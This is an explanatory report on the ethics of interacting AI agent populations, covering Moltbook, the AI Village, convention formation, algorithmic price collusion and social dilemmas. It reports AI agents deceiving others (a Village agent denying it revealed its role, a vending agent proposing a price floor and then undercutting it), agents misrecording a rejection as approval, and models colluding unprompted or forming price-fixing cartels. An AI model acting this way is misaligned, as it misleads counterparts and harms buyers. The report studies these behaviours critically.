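# Societies of Interacting AI Agents and Their Ethical Implications

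## What counts as a society of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent asked to book a cheap flight will search, compare options, fill in the forms and pay. As people and companies use more agents, the agents increasingly bargain with each other, compete for the same goods, read each other's messages and copy each other's methods. An agent society is a large population of agents with separate objectives that interact over time under shared rules. The ethics of agent societies concerns the problems that arise from these interactions, rather than those a single system raises on its own, such as biased answers or harm to its user.

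The simplest interaction is a sale. Suppose Ana wants a used bicycle and Ben has one to sell. Ana tells her agent to pay at most €400, and Ben tells his to accept nothing under €300. The agents exchange offers and settle at €340. Ana and Ben are the principals, the people the agents act for. A firm or a government can also be a principal. Each has made a delegation, which means giving an agent authority to act within stated limits.

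Delegation leaves much unstated. Ana set a price ceiling, but she did not say whether her agent may invent a rival offer, how long it should hold out, or whether it may reveal the ceiling to close quickly. The agent decides these things itself, and its alignment, the match between what it does and what Ana wants, depends largely on those decisions. Even if both agents were perfectly aligned, Ana's and Ben's interests would still conflict. Any price from €300 to €400 satisfies both sets of instructions, and each euro Ana saves within that range is a euro less for Ben.

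### Four properties of an agent society

A society of AI agents requires more than a single sale between two agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a society must have, and argues for each by describing a system that lacks it.

Their first property is individualised objectives. Each agent must pursue its own interests, or those of its user, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. The objectives need not differ. A thousand traders who all want profit qualify, because each wants profit for itself. An agent meets this condition if it could keep pursuing its objective when doing so brings it into conflict with the other agents or the platform. Ana's and Ben's agents meet it, but a team of coding agents in which one plans, one writes the code and one reviews it does not. All three serve a single purpose, so the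 reviewer and the writer have no conflict of interest even when the reviewer rejects the writer's work.

A society of agents also has rules and governance, which include shared constraints on what agents may do and can see, a way to settle disputes, and consequences for violations. Lee and colleagues contrast this with agents on the open web that each serve their own user and post and negotiate through any available channel. Such agents may interact constantly, but in the researchers' view nothing binds them into a collective.

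The third property is autonomy, which requires that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. An agent can pursue a goal set by a user, but it cannot simply follow a fixed strategy. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange do follow fixed strategies, so they don't count as a society of AI agents, even though they have rival owners, operate under strict rules and trade in enormous volume. Lee and colleagues would call this a society of the firms that run the algorithms.

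The last property is scale and complexity, meaning a large population whose members influence one another over time, producing patterns that nobody could infer by examining each member alone. A chatbot with a billion users lacks this property because its conversations do not influence one another, and two or three negotiating agents lack it because they are too few.

The requirement of shared rules is the easiest to dispute. Lee and colleagues have in mind constraints imposed by a host system or platform, but many human groups have managed without a host. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whom they cite, studied fishers and herders who wrote and policed their own rules for shared waters and pastures. If rules can grow out of interaction, a definition that requires them at the outset excludes societies that are still forming. In a recent case of interaction without a host, described by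 Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had turned the board into a communication channel during a web-retrieval task. The case is an imperfect counterexample because agents that share one company's task would fail the requirement of individualised objectives anyway, and because contract law and the terms of individual websites bind the agents' owners, if not the agents. It seems more sensible to treat shared rules as a matter of degree, which fits Lee and colleagues' own later proposal that researchers turn all four properties into adjustable quantities.

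The distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous systems is also less sharp than the trading example suggests. Humans choose a language-model agent's training and instructions too, so its conduct also results from human design, though less predictably. A market crash does the same damage whether or not the algorithms behind it reason. A population of agents can therefore matter ethically well before it counts as a society.

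Lee and colleagues do not claim that their list of four properties is complete, and they hold that no existing population has all four. Some populations come fairly close. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a platform where agents trade in markets and every transaction moves prices, so one agent's purchase changes what the next can afford. An agent's long-term objective there may come from the platform, a human, or the agent's own reflection.

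### Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest population of agents that researchers have been able to observe. It opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum modeled on Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while humans watch. Six weeks later, Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

The platform's size depends on whether one counts registered agents, agents that post or comment, or human operators. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made up to October 6, 2026 by 184,909 agents, roughly one in eight of the 1.5 million that the platform reported as registered. The security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million to about 17,000 human operators, an average of 88 agents each. The number of agents active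 in a week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. A user runs OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working permanently on the user's machine. The user also installs a file of instructions that direct the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

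*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found at least some signs of a social life among agents on such a schedule. The study followed 148,000 agents through the first month, grouped the posts of the 189 busier communities by similarity of meaning, and used a language model to judge whether each group showed a norm, meaning a recurring way of posting. At least one group did in 130 of the communities. Enforcement was tested on February 9, when agents published some 356,000 spam posts in the format of a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, 96% of everything posted that day. In communities unrelated to trading, the study found 886 posts discussing the scheme, and 305 of them were complaints, one of which protested that there were "zero actual conversations". Some complaints came from communities that the spam had never reached. Enforcement was limited, though, to a few hundred verbal objections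 in a month with a million posts.

Other researchers found very little exchange for norms to govern. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, over 40 days, 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. Reciprocity, the share of contacts in which each side writes to the other, was 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Feng and colleagues report a similar figure, 2.9%. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, measured about 20% in the first three and a half days, but even then 93.5% of comments drew no reply and a third of all messages were exact duplicates. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found "interaction without influence", meaning that votes and contact with other agents hardly change what an agent writes.

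De Marzo and colleagues found that attention on Moltbook follows patterns similar to those on human sites. A few posts draw most of the comments, and new comments decline with a post's age much as they do on Twitter. Holtz notes that similar patterns also appear in networks where nothing social is happening, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of evidence.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. A community can have a recognisable way of posting without any member having learned it from another, if agents with similar instructions end up in the same place. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which draws on 100 days of data from 179,062 agents, gives some support to this explanation, attributing communities' distinct language to which agents they attract and not to agents adapting to their neighbours. Much of the regularity also comes from the platform's operators. Zerhoudi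 and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files with what agents did after each change. Rate limits and content filters altered behaviour at once, while advice such as upvoting good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Moltbook therefore has shared rules, but its operators wrote the ones that work. These findings are not enough to establish an emergent convention, which is a regularity that a population settles into without anyone having laid it down.

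People may also have prompted some of the agents' posts. An agent that keeps to its schedule posts at regular intervals, and human prompting makes those intervals irregular. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used this difference to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six episodes that had made headlines, including an invented religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

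Timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, and the percentages deserve some caution. A faulty connection also makes the gaps between posts irregular, and the other possible signs of human involvement that Li checked, such as promotional language, did not match the timing patterns. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular patterns. But every account needed a human at that point, so the result may reflect which owners were paying attention more than which were dictating posts. Humans could certainly interfere. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

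Lee and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is large enough to be a society by their definition, but that public traces reveal too little about its agents' autonomy and objectives to call it one. That seems right, and the work on its instruction files further weakens the case for autonomy.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is nearly the opposite case, with few agents and long, close observation. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since April 1, 2025. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes the setup. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents share a group chat. Staff give them a goal, usually a new one each week, such as organising an event, selling merchandise or playing a chess tournament. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so after about 40 actions an agent writes notes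 on the information it selects and starts again from those notes. Staff send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, and agents need staff approval before contacting strangers. The Village began with four agents and had 27 by the time Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

Agents in the AI Village influence each other, for better and worse. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes an agent running OpenAI's o3 that referred to a contact list of 93 people for an event. The list did not exist, but the other agents went along with it, and the group lost more than eight hours. But in a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games were going well, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have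 alone. When staff repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on.

Kozobarich also describes cases where the group's record of events went wrong. In a game with secret saboteurs, the agent Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed its role in the chat and then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but several agents began to doubt it, and the one that had first noticed the slip apologised for spreading unverified information. During a project against poverty, the charity Heifer International politely rejected a tool the agents had built, probably with an automated reply. The agents recorded the reply in their notes as approval. By the end of the campaign, the agents were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The agents had written down conclusions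 without the doubts attached to them, and each agent that read a conclusion built on it.

Tekofsky describes such episodes as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. The Village usually has one copy of each model with one history, so a habit may come from the model or only from its accumulated notes. Working as a group may also add little to performance, since in a few trials a single agent typically did about as well as the whole Village. Some of the early success depended partly on people. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 a year later with more capable models. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following along.

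The Village falls short on two of the four properties, scale and objectives. Staff set the objectives, and the agents mostly share them. But the Village's agents do act differently because of what other agents wrote, which agents on Moltbook mostly do not.

### Whose agents they are

For the ethics of these systems, who owns the agents matters at least as much as how many there are. Sometimes many agents have one owner. In November 2026, Meta bought Conductor, an app that runs several coding agents in parallel (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). When a developer's agents interfere with each other, the developer bears most of the consequences and can stop them all. The AI Village is also mainly a single-owner case.

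When the agents have different principals, nobody is in that position. Ana can stop her own agent but not Ben's, and a result that suits her may be bad for him. Trials of this arrangement among ordinary people have begun. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes one from June 2026, in which the organisers of a month-long gathering of several hundred people in Northern California gave participants personal agents.

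Agents could also have aims of their own and act for no principal, though such agents are mostly hypothetical for now. *OpenLife* (2026), an early attempt to see what they would do, left six agents running without assigned tasks. Most of what the agents wrote was a reaction to a human or another agent, and the activity they started themselves stayed low. They lived on an allowance because they could not earn enough to support themselves. Whether such agents would have interests that count morally is a separate question.

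Real populations mix these arrangements. Moltbook has thousands of principals, many of whom run their own fleets of agents, and an outsider cannot easily tell which accounts share an owner.

### What interaction adds

Much of AI ethics examines one system and the people it affects, but interacting agents can also produce harms that no single agent causes. Suppose a thousand people in Ana's city want a bicycle. Without agents, each writes to about three sellers, so the sellers receive 3,000 enquiries in total. An agent can write to 200 sellers with almost no effort, and a diligent one will, because a wider search tends to find a better price. Now the sellers receive 200,000 enquiries. They stop answering, or they install agents to filter the messages, and a buyer who writes in person gets no reply. Every agent has done what its principal wanted, and no single enquiry has done noticeable damage,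 so someone who tested the agents one at a time would find nothing to correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety has to be a property of the institutions in which agents operate, as well as of the models.

In a society of agents, each side also acts through a delegate. When a company's chatbot deceives a customer, the customer hears the lie. But if Ben's agent invents a rival bidder and Ana's agent raises its offer in response, Ana pays more although nobody lied to her, and Ben may never learn of it. Aligning each agent with its own principal does not solve this, since an agent that serves Ben perfectly might bluff even more. An ethical account must also address what an agent owes the other side's principal, which its own principal's instructions cannot settle alone.

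AI agents are also easy to copy. If Ana's agent has a weakness that lets a seller persuade it to pay its maximum price, every buyer with the same agent is vulnerable, and a seller who discovers the weakness can exploit it against all of them. Copying also makes the number of participants uninformative. Reviews, petitions and waiting lists rely on counting participants, which is reasonable as long as participants are hard to produce. Li found that four accounts on Moltbook wrote 32% of all comments over two weeks, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% only after the platform intervened.

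## Conventions and prices that no one chose

People in many countries greet each other with a handshake, although nobody ordered them to and a bow would do just as well. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) defines conventions as "unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behavior" that a group shares. A pattern is arbitrary if another would have served equally well, and emergent if nobody prescribed it.

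Instructions, agreements and matching individual habits can all look like conventions from outside. Moltbook's agents all fetch a checklist every 30 minutes, but they are following an instruction and would stop if the operators changed the file. In an agreement, the parties exchange promises, so each can say what it accepted and when. Matching habits are harder to tell apart from a convention. If every buyer's agent opens by offering 80% of the asking price because all of them run on the same model, they would do so even if they had never met. In a convention, each agent does what it does because the others do it. A researcher can therefore identify a convention by changing what the others do and seeing whether the agent follows.

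### The naming game

Ashery and colleagues tested whether language models form conventions by having them play a naming game. A program picks two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent sees the same ten letters in shuffled order and chooses one without knowing its partner's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each then learns what the other chose. An agent's prompt includes a record of its last five encounters but no mention of the wider population, and agents earn points only for matching their current partner.

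At first the agents rarely match, since two agents choosing evenly among ten letters agree one time in ten. The population converges because of how agents react to success and failure. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 that matched in their first encounter repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and agents that fail to match it usually switch to it. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by about round 15, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

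Over many runs, some letters became the group's convention far more often than others, though each would win about equally often if the agents had no favourites. Individual preferences partly explain this. Given the whole alphabet, agents tend to pick A before they have met anyone, and the group settles on A. But groups also developed a bias when their agents showed none individually. Choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. That share was 48.7% after one encounter and 56.3% after two.

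The bias comes from how the agents read their own histories. An agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, plays M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history plays Q next only 45% of the time, whereas a symmetrical rule would make it 85%. This difference means M is played slightly more often, so later agents succeed with it more often and the population shifts toward M.

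Asking each agent for its favourite letter would not reveal the group's bias, but one agent's responses to different histories of encounters can be enough to predict it. In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every memory an agent could have, a total of 1,365 memories when agents remember five encounters. Populations simulated from these records alone closely matched direct runs with the models. Such a prediction requires the tester to know which histories to try and how the agents will meet, which nobody knows in advance in a real market.

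The follow-up used socially loaded words instead of letters, which makes it easier to see why a collective bias might matter. When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents leaned about the same way in all four models tested, but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

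The outcome was also more certain in larger groups. When groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and almost always with 1,000. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. A trial with a few dozen agents may therefore be little help in predicting the outcome of a deployment with thousands.

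A settled convention usually lasts, but a determined minority can overturn it. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and then introduced agents that always played the other. A few of these agents only unsettled the group, but with enough of them everyone else switched. Theoretical models predict that this critical mass is between 10% and 40% of a population, and an experiment with human subjects found 25%. In the language-model populations it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group would have drifted towards the established letter anyway. The 2% figure is one agent in a population of 48. Agents in that population remembered three encounters instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway.

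Each experiment used copies of a single model in a game that rewards agents for matching, and the models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments show that agents can form conventions without help, but not how often they will do so when matching brings no reward. On Moltbook, as the previous section described, researchers have found little sign of such conventions.

### Roles that nobody assigned

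Identical agents can also become different through interaction. *SwarmWorld*, an August 2026 study by Pal, Wang and Buehler, placed hundreds of copies of the same agent in a simulated world where they could design devices and write the programs that run them. According to Envisioning's summary of the study, *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents were then removed and a simulator tested the devices against disturbances the agents had not seen. Over time some agents became explorers, while others built, looked after existing devices or coordinated. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the study: "No agent was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker".

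The agents learned mostly by looking at what others had built, and less by talking. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces left in a shared environment. According to Envisioning, the societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies than the best of many agents searching alone, although the lone searchers did about as well at finding the strongest device.

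A division of labour passes the same test as a convention, since an agent can only be a caretaker if others are building, although it is not strictly a convention because its members do different things. Nobody chose it either, and it is hard to see whom it harms. So what is wrong with some unchosen patterns can't simply be that nobody chose them.

### How high prices can hold without an agreement

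Prices are a more troubling case. Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle lamp, and each has an agent that sets its price every week. The table shows a shop's weekly earnings, in hundreds of euros, for each pair of prices.

| This shop's price | Other shop charges high | Other shop charges low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 6 | 1 |
| Low | 8 | 3 |

If the shops met only once, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. It would earn 8 instead of 6 if the other charged the high price, and 3 instead of 1 if the other charged the low price. Both would therefore charge the low price and earn 3, although each would earn 6 if both charged the high price.

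When the game repeats, a shop can respond to last week's price. Suppose each agent charges the high price as long as the other does, and switches to the low price for good after the first cut. Let *w* be the weight a shop gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the price high is worth 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − *w*). Undercutting brings in 8 once and 3 in every later week, which adds up to 8 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good when

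6 ≥ 8(1 − *w*) + 3*w*, or *w* ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

With a weight of 0.5, loyalty is worth 12 and undercutting 11. With a weight of 0.3, loyalty is worth about 8.6 and undercutting 9.3, so the high price collapses. Agents that change prices every few minutes should meet the condition easily, because profit a few minutes from now is worth almost as much as profit now.

Meeting the condition makes high prices possible but not inevitable. It is also stable for both agents to always charge the low price, because a shop that raised its price alone would earn 1 instead of 3.

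Buyers pay more when the shops don't undercut each other. The shops earn 12 between them at the high price, compared with 6 at the low price. If people buy the same number of lamps either way, the extra 6 comes entirely from buyers. If some go without a lamp, buyers lose more than the shops gain, because those who drop out are also worse off and nobody receives what they lose. Ana's agent will not find her a cheaper lamp even if it compares every offer in town.

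### What pricing agents do

The finding that algorithms can learn to charge above-competitive prices on their own goes back mainly to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates the table by trial and error. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but after long training they charged more than competing firms would. When one seller cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several periods.

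The training was slow and costly, and competitors could easily exploit the trained algorithms, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced these algorithms with agents running on GPT-4, which need no such training. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

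Prices rose above the competitive level in these experiments too, and how far they rose depended on prompt wording that would seem ordinary to any manager. One version of the prompt repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs with each version, the first produced higher prices and brought the firms' combined profit close to what a monopolist would earn.

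One possible reason is that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. The researchers report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

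This does not prove that anything like a cartel exists. In the lamp example, the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, but high prices alone do not show whether anyone would retaliate. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested the threat directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the rival's next moves with those in the original. They counted the rival's response as punishment only if it cut its price by more than a firm maximising its current profit would, and if the cut was unprofitable.

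Q-learners punished a seller that cut its price. They cut their own prices by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished, matching a 10% cut in full, and its prices were cartel-like in only two of eight sessions. The others often arrived at high prices through rules that had little to do with their rivals. Multiplying the currency unit by ten changed some models' prices relative to the competitive level, which suggests that they had fixed on particular numbers. Most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Two sellers can therefore both keep prices high for fear of retaliation that neither would carry out, and the first to cut its price would profit.

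Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a copy of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup to its cost regardless of what the other seller did. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at the monopoly level but not to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned in some runs to match the cuts. When they paired each trained agent with its own copy, both the agents that had only learned not to cut prices and those that matched cuts could earn the same cartel-level profits. Only the agents that matched cuts would have defended those profits, and only against large cuts.

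The forced price cut is the same test that separates a convention from a sum of habits. By that test, many of the high prices reported for language-model agents are habits, and calling them collusion overstates what the agents do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language-model firms decide how much of several goods to produce. They classified half of 90 runs as severe collusion, and banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. The same caution applies to these results, because the measures show how far the firms divided the market between them, not whether either would have punished the other for deviating.

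There is less evidence from real markets, and most of it concerns older software. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research that found repricing software widespread on Amazon Marketplace, which suggests that much of the competition there is between programs. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though such firms may differ from others in many ways.

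Agents that can write to each other don't need to rely on unspoken threats. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. They could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to an account of the test that Reece (2026) quotes. It gave up one cent a bottle for a chance at its competitors' customers, as in the 8-against-1 outcome of the lamp game.

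TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. More capable models may be more inclined to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. These were explicit agreements rather than conventions, but the agents proposed them without being told to.

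### Terms without an author

Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, draws a political argument from such findings in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). The argument begins with the account of representation in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which someone who acts for another is an actor and the person who owns the action is its author. An actor's covenant binds the author if the actor had the authority to make it. Every bargain has an author on each side, so when the two agents settled on €340, Ana had bought a bicycle from Ben.

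Baronchelli's next premise is that, over thousands of such bargains, the agents come to expect a certain price for a used bicycle, the usual conditions of sale, and an opening bid high enough to be worth answering. No principal authorised these conventions. Ana, for example, delegated only the purchase of one bicycle. But the conventions limit what everyone can get. If sellers' agents have come to ignore opening offers below 90% of the asking price, Ana's agent cannot usefully start lower, whatever she told it. "The terms they settle into have no author", Baronchelli writes. Authorising a bargain does little to establish who may set or challenge those terms, so they need some other justification.

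The reasoning is sound, since permission for each part of something is not permission for the whole, but the factual premise is weaker. Baronchelli cites work by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, and says that the firms' agents "learned to respond to one another". That describes the Q-learners, but Tran and Yu's test suggests that it does not describe most language models working from a prompt. The conclusion still holds, because a buyer who pays too much because of the sellers' unrelated habits has not authorised the going price either.

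A sceptic will reply that no one chose the prices in human markets or the words in human languages either. Few people think the price of bread, or the word for it, needs anyone's authorisation. If terms that no one chose were illegitimate, most of social life would be too.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks terms that no one chose are illegitimate, but Baronchelli's argument requires only that their legitimacy does not come from authorised bargains. Human conventions can usually be defended on other grounds. Speakers of a language all gain from using the same word for bread, and hardly anyone loses from which word it is. A competitive price can be defended because a baker who charges too much will lose customers to another. People also live under the terms they create, so they can notice a bad one, complain about it and try something else.

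Some of these defences weaken when agents make the deals. Ana sees the price she paid but not the thousand conversations that made it normal, so she is less likely to notice when a term has become unfavourable to her.

The words of a human language depend on a long history of accidents and on what its speakers needed. Chance mattered less in the follow-up to the naming game, where large populations running on one model settled on the same convention nearly every time. When that happens, the company that trained the model has in effect determined the convention, without intending to or knowing it. Competition between models would weaken this influence, but researchers have not yet studied populations that mix models in this game.

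People can also set terms while hiding their role. If 2% of a population can overturn a convention, someone who runs enough agents can establish a new one and let it pass for a result of market forces. Similarly, a firm that tries both of Fish and colleagues' prompts and keeps the more profitable one has chosen high prices, even if it never contacts a competitor. It is therefore worth checking whether anyone chose a term before asking what justifies it as an unchosen one.

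### Cooperation and collusion

People often admire the kind of behaviour that sustains a cartel. An agent that keeps its side of an arrangement, forgoes a quick gain and answers betrayal in kind would make a good partner in a shared project. The two lamp shops do this, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Judging agents by how well they cooperate therefore cannot separate the good cases from the bad ones, so it is better to ask who is harmed. This report uses "collusion" to mean cooperation between agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of others. The lamp shops collude because they gain at their customers' expense, whereas the agents in the naming game gain by matching and affect nobody else.

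Work on collusion within teams uses a similar idea. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents with a common task and defines collusion as some of them coordinating to steer the result away from the group's objective. It measures the harm to the group as the loss to that objective. When two agents had a secret channel, most of the models tested showed some collusion without being prompted to collude. Agents also often planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that did not carry out the plan.

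Nakamura and colleagues present one message as an example of unprompted collusion. In it, an agent privately tells its partner which task it is taking, suggests that the partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. In an open channel, this would be ordinary teamwork. The same wording is collusion if the pair leave the worst jobs to everyone else, so judging the message requires knowing how the arrangement affects the other agents.

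The test needs a baseline, because every bargain costs someone something. Suppose the agents of a hundred bicycle buyers refuse to pay more than €320. Ben earns less than he would from buyers who don't coordinate. If he was one of many sellers and €340 was a competitive price, the buyers have formed a cartel of their own. If Ben's agent had been colluding with other sellers' agents to keep prices at €340, the buyers have only recovered what that collusion cost them. Losses should be measured against what people could have expected if neither side had coordinated against the other.

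Fishers who agree to limit their catch are a harder case. They restrict supply, as a cartel does, and this year's buyers pay more for fish. But without the limit there may be no fish to buy in ten years, so at least some of the buyers who pay more also benefit, whereas the lamp buyers get nothing in return for the higher price. If the fishers' agents set a limit much stricter than the stock needs to recover, the extra restriction is collusion, even though the same agents enforce it through the same rule.

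Some harmful patterns are not collusion. If a population of agents that write job advertisements settled on "his" as the default, some applicants might be put at a disadvantage, but the agents and their principals would gain nothing that another word wouldn't have given them. High prices that result from sellers' unrelated habits also fall outside the definition, because the sellers are not cooperating, even though their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Whether a pattern is collusion matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy.

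Sol promised the other sellers that it would overcharge for drinks, so that it could then undercut them by one cent. That deception is a bad sign in an agent that will also deal with customers and suppliers. But the buyers had no part in the deal, and they were better off once Sol broke it.

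## How well-behaved agents can produce bad outcomes together

Collusion makes somebody better off at others' expense, but agents can also leave every principal worse off while each does its job faithfully. Every agent can choose what is best for its own principal, whatever the other agents do, and all the principals can still end up with less than if every agent had chosen differently. One example is enough to prove that this can happen, though it would not show how often it does.

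Suppose ten agents, each with a different principal, use the same booking website, which slows down under heavy load. Each agent may run one extra batch of searches. A batch finds deals worth 3 units to the agent's principal and causes delays that do 5 units of harm, split equally among the ten principals. Running a batch therefore brings the agent's own principal 3 units of benefit and 0.5 of harm, a net gain of 2.5, however many other agents run theirs.

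| Agents that run a batch | Result for a principal whose agent runs one | Result for a principal whose agent holds back | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

An agent that acts in its principal's best interest will run the batch in every case. If it alone holds back, its principal ends at −4.5 instead of −2. So all ten agents run their batches and every principal ends at −2, although each would have ended at 0 if no agent had run one. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone.

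As with the thousand bicycle buyers, no agent has let its principal down, and a principal might well complain about an agent that held back. The trouble arises because each principal bears only a tenth of the delay its agent causes. Someone who owned all ten agents would lose 2 on every batch and would tell them to stop. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of the sites offline.

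Repetition can help, as it did for the lamp shops. If all ten agents respond to any breach by running their batches from then on, the offender's principal gets 2.5 once and −2 in every later round. By the same calculation, holding back is at least as good as breaching when the weight on the next round is at least 2.5/4.5, or about 0.56.

The kind of threat that keeps lamp prices high would protect everyone here. But it is fragile in a group of ten, because one faulty or newly arrived agent can set off the punishment, which also harms the nine that kept to the arrangement.

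### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of interacting agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together. In a conflict, agents with different objectives reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility, and the ten booking agents are in conflict even if none of them has any information about the others. Collusion, which the previous section covered, is cooperation where people want competition.

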